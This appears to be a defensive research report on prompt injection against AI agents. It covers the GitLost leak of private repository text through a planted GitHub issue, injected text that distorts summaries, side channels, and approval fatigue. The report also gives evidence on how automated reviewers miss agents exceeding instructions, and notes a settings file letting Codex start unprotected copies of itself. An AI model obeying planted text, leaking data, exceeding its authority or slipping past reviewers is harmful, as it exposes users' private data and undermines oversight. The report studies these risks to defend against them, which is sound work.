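SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* follows Noma in treating GitLost as a flaw in GitHub's product. GitHub designed Agentic Workflows assuming that an attacker might take over the agent. In the test, a plausible message in an issue was enough to get private text published. Levi attributes the leak to the system's failure to separate its own instructions from what users write.

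Expert Insights calls the workflow misconfigured. GitHub's documentation supports this view, since an agent can read other private repositories only if the owner supplies an extra credential. Several developers made the same point in comments on the issue that Levi published. They argued that Noma had created a token with access to private repositories and given it to an agent that answers strangers, and that GitHub could not prevent this.

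The critics are right that Noma chose to grant the access, so GitLost does not show that a workflow with default credentials leaks private files. But some real teams have probably made the same choice, because one token for a whole organisation is more convenient than a separate token for each repository. GitHub's `allowed-repos` setting can limit which repositories the agent may read, but it defaults to `"all"`, meaning every repository that the token can reach.

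The two readings explain different stages of the attack. Misconfiguration explains why the agent could open the private file. It does not explain why the file's contents could then leave in a public comment, which a product that treats its agent as hostile could reasonably be expected to check for. The distinction matters for the company with the issue-sorting agent because it gave the agent private files on purpose, and withdrawing the credential would mean giving up the feature.

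### GitHub's response

Noma told GitHub about the flaw before publishing. When the first reports appeared, GitHub had not released a code fix, and it did not reply to questions from The Register. Levi's team had proposed adding a warning to the documentation about sharing keys between repositories, but GitHub had not yet added it. Forkast reports that GitHub did update its documentation to describe the vulnerable configuration, but issued no security advisory and no CVE, the standard public identifier for a software flaw. Both accounts could be true if GitHub updated the documentation after the first reports.

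A relevant change to the code followed within a week. GitHub's *feat* (2026), which the company merged on 12 July, concerns default limits on the flow of data from private repositories to public places. One limit concerns which repositories the agent may read, and the other takes account of who can see the place where output goes. The change lets a developer opt out in either of two ways:

| Opt-out | Effect | Under strict mode |
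|---|---|---|
| Blanket | Switches off both limits for all tool servers | The compiler rejects it |
| Selective | Exempts named tool servers from the visibility limit | Still allowed |

The visibility limit may therefore not cover every server, even in strict mode. The example in GitHub's documentation exempts GitHub's own server, through which Noma's agent read the private file.

If the limits work as their names suggest, a workflow like Noma's would now be confined to public repositories unless its author opted out. Someone would have to repeat the test to confirm that. The change does not mention GitLost, and GitHub's gateway specification had already defined the limits, so the timing is weak evidence that Noma's report prompted the change.

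GitHub has since made Agentic Workflows generally available. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) points out that the product's read-only defaults and separate write jobs do not cover direct write permissions or custom jobs that a developer adds. Each is another channel that the developer has permitted but GitHub's standard checks may not examine.

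### What narrows a permitted channel

The most reliable measure is to reduce what the agent can read. A token that covers one repository cannot expose the others. The documentation for GitHub's gateway, *gh-aw-mcpg*, describes policies that confine an agent to a single repository, to one owner's repositories or to public ones. GitHub Next notes that such a filter can only narrow a token's access, so at worst a mistake in the filter leaves the agent with all the access the token gives. The company could also copy the few documents the agent needs into a separate repository and keep anything confidential out of it.

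Noma recommends, among other things, restricting what an agent may post in public. Limiting the agent to a fixed set of replies would make it hard to leak a document, but also hard to give a helpful answer. Labels that follow the data, as in FIDES, would block the leak, along with legitimate comments that draw on a private file.

GitHub's tool server had the same weakness in May 2025, and Willison wrote in *GitHub MCP exploited* that he did not know the best fix. The private-to-public limits partly fix this for workflows on GitHub, but they do not cover an agent that reads private data through one company's tool and posts publicly through another's.

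### Harm that is only text

An injection can do damage without causing any tool call. Suppose a manager asks an assistant built on CaMeL to summarise a supplier's contract. The privileged model writes a short program that reads the file, has the quarantined model summarise it and shows the summary. Text hidden in the contract leads the quarantined model to leave out a penalty clause. The program still runs as planned, every tag is correct, and no data goes to anyone who should not have it.

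The CaMeL and Progent papers treat this kind of attack as out of scope, and Lockdown Mode does not prevent it either.

Narisetty and colleagues explain such exclusions by arguing that a chatbot saying something harmful is a failure of content, while an agent doing something harmful is a failure of authorisation, which is what action-level defences address. This is a sensible way to divide the engineering work, since code can check a recipient but not the fairness of a summary. It is less useful for measuring harm, because a manager who signs a bad contract because of an unfair summary may lose more than a hijacked agent could have spent within its payment limit.

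The misreported solver answers in Huang and Deng's tests and the missed security flaw in GitInject are harms of this kind. Both experiments show that the attack works, but neither measures how often it succeeds against current frontier models summarising ordinary documents.

AutoDojo's low attack success rates against action-level defences do not apply here, because its attackers tried to make the agent call a tool or change a call's arguments. Ma and colleagues note that their method could be used for any goal an attacker can express as text, so researchers could use it to measure false summaries if they had a reliable way to score them. Scoring is difficult because an injection might also fool a model acting as judge, and ordinary code usually cannot tell a misleading summary from a fair one.

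A false summary can also lead to an action later. If the agent saves it to memory or passes it to another agent, a system with labels can still mark it as untrusted and restrict what follows. But if the manager reads the summary and then tells the assistant to accept the contract, the instruction comes from a trusted user and doesn't carry the untrusted label, so a rule about provenance would not block it.

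Having ordinary code display the answer, the remedy in Huang and Deng's setting, works for totals and yes-or-no results. For everything else the available measures only make the deception easier to notice:

- The interface can show the relevant passages of the source next to the summary.
- The program can remove text that a person would not see, as GitHub's tool server does with invisible characters.
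- The interface can warn that a reply depends on untrusted text. FIDES already records this in its labels.
- A person can read the original before an important decision.

Showing the source helps only if the user looks at it, and many people ask for a summary because they do not intend to. None of these measures helps if the document itself is false, since an accurate summary of a false bug report is still misleading.

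### Side channels and implicit flows

An agent can reveal private data without sending any of it. If a private plan determines which of two prepared replies the agent posts, as in the CaMeL example, a reader can infer something about the plan from the reply. Security researchers call this an implicit flow. Side channels, such as timing, errors or the number of calls the agent makes, can reveal information similarly.

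The amount that leaks this way is usually small. If an observer can distinguish k outcomes, a single observation reveals at most

log₂ k

bits. A yes-or-no outcome gives at most one bit, and n separate observations of it give at most n bits, enough to distinguish 2ⁿ possibilities. An access token of 40 random letters and digits contains more than 200 bits, so an outsider would need at least 200 yes-or-no observations to learn all of it. Some secrets are much shorter. Whether a company plans to fix a certain fault, or is in talks with a certain buyer, is a single bit.

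Action-level rules often miss these leaks because they examine the contents and destination of a call. In a reference monitor's terms, Narisetty and colleagues explain, a side channel is a failure of complete mediation, since information leaves by a route that the monitor does not check. They compared seven designs that enforce rules outside the model, based on the designers' own descriptions:

| Design | Protects confidentiality | Implicit flows and side channels |
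|---|---|---|
| Dual LLM | Partly | Not addressed |
| CaMeL | Yes | Designers demonstrate side channels |
| FIDES | Yes | Improves on earlier systems, with stated trade-offs |
| Progent | Partly | Not applicable |
| Conseca | Partly | Designers note a risk from adversarial planning |
| RTBAS | Yes | Partly, by rules of thumb |
| FORGE | Partly | Depends on the policy |

None of the seven closes these routes completely. Progent's "not applicable" does not mean it prevents these leaks, because Progent does not track where data goes. GitHub's threat model excludes such leaks, so a leak of this kind would not break any promise the company has made.

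There is good evidence that such leaks are possible, since CaMeL's designers demonstrated them against their own system and had no reason to exaggerate. How much a real attacker could extract from a working product depends on how often they can trigger the agent, how closely they can watch it and how much its behaviour varies for unrelated reasons. Timing is a noisy signal because a language model's response times vary a good deal anyway, although repeated observations can average out some of the noise.

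The strict mode of CaMeL's interpreter narrows implicit flows but also refuses more harmless calls, which is why FIDES leaves such flows alone. Simpler measures reduce what an observer can learn. A company can limit how often one outsider may start a run, return the same error message for every failure, and release replies at fixed times. It can also bar agents that strangers can trigger from basing decisions on private data. For most companies, this class probably deserves less attention than harm through a permitted channel. In Noma's test, such a channel exposed a whole file in one comment.

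### The surviving classes compared

In this table, the strength of the evidence refers to whether each class of attack can succeed while following the rules, not to how often attackers use it.

| Class | Rule it satisfies | Strength of evidence | Known mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content that steers the task | The user asked the agent to take the action or its details from the content, and the payment tool is permitted | Strong for filters, with measured rates on two benchmarks, though there are few action-open cases. Weaker for action-level rules, where measured success was at most 11% on AgentDojo | Fully specified requests; checks on where each value came from; approved payees and caps on amounts |
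| Harm through a permitted channel | The agent has no write access, and the comment is of a permitted type and goes to a permitted place | Moderate. GitLost worked on the real product, but in Noma's own repositories, with no success rate and with strict mode unconfirmed | Tokens and settings that cover only the necessary repositories; limits on private-to-public flows; labels that follow the data |
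| Harm that is only text | The agent makes no forbidden call and sends no data out | Moderate. Experiments measured it on small models and in code review, and CaMeL's designers and OpenAI acknowledge it | Answers displayed by ordinary code where possible; source passages beside the summary; a person reading the original |
| Side channels and implicit flows | No private text appears in any permitted message | Good that the leaks exist, from CaMeL's designers. Little on how much an attacker could extract in practice | Tracking of control dependencies; uniform errors and timing; limits on how often outsiders can start a run |

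## Exceptions, approval requests and gaps in coverage

The attacks described so far succeed while the rules are in force. Attacks can also succeed when a user switches the rules off, works in a product they do not cover, or approves an exception.

### Opt-outs and uncovered products

On personal and small-business accounts, a user can turn off Lockdown Mode for a single chat from a label in the message box. The change applies only to that chat, so nobody can accidentally leave the mode off everywhere. But people will mostly turn it off when they need live web pages or agent mode, the features through which data can leak. Lockdown Mode doesn't change how memory works, so a confidential detail saved during a protected chat might also be available in an unprotected one, depending on the user's memory settings.

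The mode does not affect network access in Codex. This doesn't matter to a lawyer who only uses ChatGPT, but a developer who gives both products the same confidential files may wrongly assume that the setting protects those files in both.

In a managed workspace, an administrator assigns people to a Lockdown Mode role. A second role cannot restore a capability that the Lockdown role restricts, so a member needs the workspace owner's help to get it back. The administrator also chooses the apps, so protection may differ greatly between companies that use the mode.

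A true-or-false setting in the workflow file controls GitHub's strict mode, and GitHub says authors can set it to false for development and testing. A workflow compiled that way fails on a public repository, but the documented error does not mention private ones, which may also contain text from outsiders, such as customers' emails. The setting turns all the checks on or off together, so an author who objects to one has to give up the rest.

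According to GitHub, an author who wants to suppress one of its threat-detection rules must identify the rule and write down a reason, and can set a date on which the rule comes back into force. The other rules still apply, and a colleague can later check whether the reason still holds.

### OpenAI's ranking of app permissions

To help administrators choose apps for people in Lockdown Mode, OpenAI ranks what an app can do by the risk of data theft:

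| Action | Risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reading or writing through an untrusted app | High | OpenAI recommends only trusted apps |
| Writing through a trusted app, where many people or unknown people can see the result | High | An attacker may be able to see the result |
| Writing through a trusted app, where few people can see the result | Medium | The action changes something, but only trusted people should see it |
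| Reading through a trusted app | Medium, but lower than writing | It can supply data to steal, but makes no change that an attacker could see |
| Searching an index that an administrator manages | Medium | It can avoid live requests to the outside service, but can still expose sensitive data |

OpenAI gives no specific reason for ranking reads through untrusted apps as high. A likely reason is that even a read sends the app's operator a request, which could carry private data.

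A write that outsiders can see ranks highest because an attacker can complete a theft just by looking at the place where the agent wrote, without controlling a server or breaking into an account. A calendar entry or a public comment can work as well as an upload.

So the risk depends on the audience as well as the action. Posting to a team's chat channel is a medium-risk write while only employees can read it. If someone later invites a contractor, the same permission may become high risk, even though nobody has changed a setting in ChatGPT. An administrator would have to review the audience of each permitted write from time to time.

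### What an approval request shows

Some tasks require an agent to act on untrusted content, such as a supplier's bill. The usual safeguard is an approval request, in which the program describes an action to the user and proceeds only if the user agrees. CaMeL, FIDES and Progent can request approval when their rules would otherwise block a call. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found approval requests in 15 of the 21 agent products they examined.

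Approval requests from coding agents often show a command but not its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found uninformative requests in 31 of them. A request to run a Python setup script, for example, looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

To detect an injection, the user also needs to know why the agent is proposing an action. Suppose the issue-sorting agent asks an employee to approve a comment. The employee can read the comment, but may not recognise a sentence from an internal design document or realise that a stranger requested it in an issue. If the system displays only the tool call, the employee has to guess where the sentence came from. A system that labels data could show its source.

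People often make that guess by considering whether the action fits the task. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the permission questions, 67.3% said they were less likely to approve a request that did not match the task. This check would catch a clumsy injection, but probably not a forged bill when the user has asked the agent to pay bills, or an issue like the one in GitLost, which read like a colleague's ordinary request.

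### Approval by habit

In the same survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their diligence, so the real figures are probably worse.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve nearly all of its permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the rate at 93%, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put it at 97%. Most requests are harmless and a careful person would approve them too, so these rates do not prove that users are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, so they evidently pay attention to some kinds of request.

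An experiment by Anthropic is better evidence of carelessness. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. At one point in each session, it replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

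The testers were not working on their own projects and may have cared less about the damage. Anthropic also used the result to justify replacing most requests with an automated check. Even so, a drop of this size within a session suggests that repetition makes people less attentive.

*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player missed a third of those. Only 20.8% of players caught every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. People do better when they expect an attack, and someone at work has less reason to expect one because real attacks are far rarer than in the game.

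Frequent approval requests also lead people to create standing exceptions. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) studied 16 people, 13 of whom said they chose "Always Allow" simply to make requests go away. By June 2026, nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules permit any Python or Node program, which is almost the same as permitting everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval requests switched off altogether.

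*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same behaviour among Codex users at OpenAI. One settings file always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with the protections off.

A repository's owner cannot create these exceptions for other people. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a project's settings file cannot switch a user into the mode that skips approval requests or the mode that sends them to an automated reviewer. Without this restriction, an attacker might be able to turn off the requests by proposing a change to that file.

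Asking users to write the rules does not seem to solve the problem. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared user-written policies with case-by-case approval and automated review. Salerno and colleagues report that, across its 113 participants, the policies blocked fewer of the agent's unauthorised actions than either alternative. Participants had set most of their rules to "ask", which left the decision for later, and then approved most of the actions that went too far.

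### Models that answer the requests

Anthropic and OpenAI now offer modes in which a second model answers most approval requests. In OpenAI's version, called Auto-review, the agent works freely inside a sandbox, an isolated area with limited file and network access. When it needs to act outside the sandbox, the request goes to a reviewing agent instead of a person. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this changes the reviewer but doesn't give the agent more permissions.

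Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and Auto-review approved 713 of the remaining 720. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the seven refusals, so it stopped to ask a person only three times. Without Auto-review, a person would have received all 720 requests and had good reason to refuse perhaps one in a hundred. This helps explain why people stop reading approval requests.

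The reviewing models miss some dangerous actions:

| Reviewer | Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's auto mode | 52 real cases in which the agent exceeded its instructions | 17% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Codex's Auto-review | Synthetic cases in which the agent exceeded its instructions | 9.7% |
| Codex's Auto-review | Synthetic injections aimed at running code, stealing secrets or uploading data | 0.7% |

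The 17% is only about nine cases. In most of those Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Trębacz and colleagues report a 9.8% miss rate for injections when they include destructive deletions and data tampering, but consider many of those misses too minor to matter.

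Claude Code's classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but no tool results. Text planted in a web page therefore cannot reach it directly, but the classifier may be unable to tell where a value in a call came from. Codex's reviewer also reads shortened tool results and can look things up, according to *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026). This gives it more context but also exposes it to planted text.

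Anthropic commissioned a comparison from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each in July 2026. No attack succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but this is weak evidence of auto mode's value because only 0.09% succeeded against the same models with no permission checks. The effect of a reviewer is easier to see with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. The attack texts were fixed, the testers had developed them against an older Claude model, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

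An automated reviewer is probably better than a tired person, but it is still a model. If it can approve an action that a strict rule has stopped, the protection at that point again depends on a model's judgement. Trębacz and colleagues found cases in which attackers could mislead the reviewer, and they do not expect systems of this kind to give firm guarantees.

### Questions from the agent

An agent may also stop because the user's request is incomplete. In *ASPI*, Sehwag, Shan and colleagues (2026) studied whether asking for the missing detail makes an agent easier to attack. They took AgentDojo's tasks and removed from each request one detail that the agent could not find elsewhere, such as the recipient of a message. The agent then had to call a tool to ask the user for it.

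The benchmark contains 728 pairs of a user task and an attacker goal. In the ordinary version, the request is complete and the injection arrives in a tool result. In the other version, it arrives in the answer to the agent's question, alongside the missing detail. The researchers tested ten models, including these:

| Model | Attack success, ordinary tool result | Attack success, answer to a question |
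|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.8% | 34.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 24.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.2% | 35.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.1% | 63.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Near zero | Near zero |

This comparison changes both whether the agent has asked a question and how the injection reaches it. Sehwag and colleagues separated these effects by putting the injection in an ordinary tool result after the agent had asked its question. Attack success then rose by only 2.3 to 5 percentage points for the Gemini models, barely changed for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, and fell for DeepSeek and Qwen models. Most of the danger therefore comes from the agent trusting the answer it asked for.

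To exploit this, an attacker has to get text into the answer. That could happen if the user pastes in part of a stranger's email, or if the question goes through a shared channel where others can reply. Agents under attack often completed both the user's task and the attacker's, so the user might notice nothing wrong.

Two simple defences reduced attack success somewhat. For Gemini 3 Flash, filtering incoming text reduced it from 35.7% to 27.0%, and limiting the available tools reduced it to 23.9%. The researchers did not test adaptive attacks, and each task involved only one question about one missing detail. They think longer exchanges would give attackers more opportunities.

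If an approval request accepts only "approve" or "deny", the reply can't contain planted text. Where possible, a product could also replace free-text answers to questions with a short list of choices, such as the user's existing contacts.

### When defences block legitimate work

Users see more refusals and approval requests when a defence misjudges legitimate work. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) built the *AgentDyn* benchmark to measure these misjudgements. It has 60 user tasks and 560 attack cases. Tasks take 7.1 steps on average, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo, and require the agent to revise its plan along the way. Every task includes at least one helpful third-party instruction, such as a note on a checkout page to log in first.

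These are the results with GPT-4o:

| Defence | Tasks completed without attacks | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 63.3% | 31.2% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 27.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 60.0% | 27.2% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| ProtectAI | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Tool Filter | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% |

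With this model, every defence that brought attack success below 5% also reduced task completion by at least 23 percentage points, though for different reasons. PIGuard and ProtectAI flag helpful instructions as attacks. Tool Filter selects tools at the start and removes some that turn out to be necessary later. CaMeL's fixed program cannot adapt to what the agent finds. Progent's permission errors accumulate until it has blocked nearly every useful tool.

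With Prompt Guard 2, the agent completed only 20.8% of its tasks under attack, because the filter discards whole tool results, including the information the agent needs. The filter seems harmless when there are no attacks, but an attacker who only wants to stop the issue-sorting agent from working could trigger the filter deliberately.

Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist injection, had the best balance, completing 55.0% of tasks and letting through 9.0% of attacks. The benchmark used fixed attacks that Li and colleagues consider weak against the latest models, so it is a better guide to lost work than to security.

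The test setup also removed approval requests, which real products rely on. The agents kept stopping to ask for confirmation, so the researchers told them to finish every task without asking. In a real product, some of the blocked tasks would have become approval requests. AgentDyn did not study how users respond to these requests, but the records from Claude Code and Codex suggest that a developer whose agent stops at every second step will probably write a broad rule or switch the restrictions off, and that this exception will still be in place when an attack arrives.

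### The case for optional modes

There is a good argument for not imposing the strictest settings on everyone. OpenAI says that Lockdown Mode is "not intended for everyone" and aims it at people and organisations that handle sensitive data. Someone planning a holiday with ChatGPT would lose deep research and live browsing to prevent an attack they may never face, and would soon want to turn the mode off. An executive with merger documents has more to lose and more reason to put up with stale search results. In a managed workspace, a company can turn the mode on for its legal team but not for its designers.

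GitHub's choice to turn strict mode on by default also makes sense, because developers deal with the compiler's errors only once, while setting up a workflow. Strict mode can therefore be on for everyone without producing constant approval requests. A ChatGPT user, by contrast, would run into Lockdown Mode's limits throughout the day.

People will turn on an optional mode only if they recognise that they need it. An assistant who handles an executive's email may never think of themselves as a target, although an attacker could reach the executive's documents through their account. Organisations can partly solve this by assigning the mode based on the data each person can access. People with personal accounts have to decide for themselves whether they need it.
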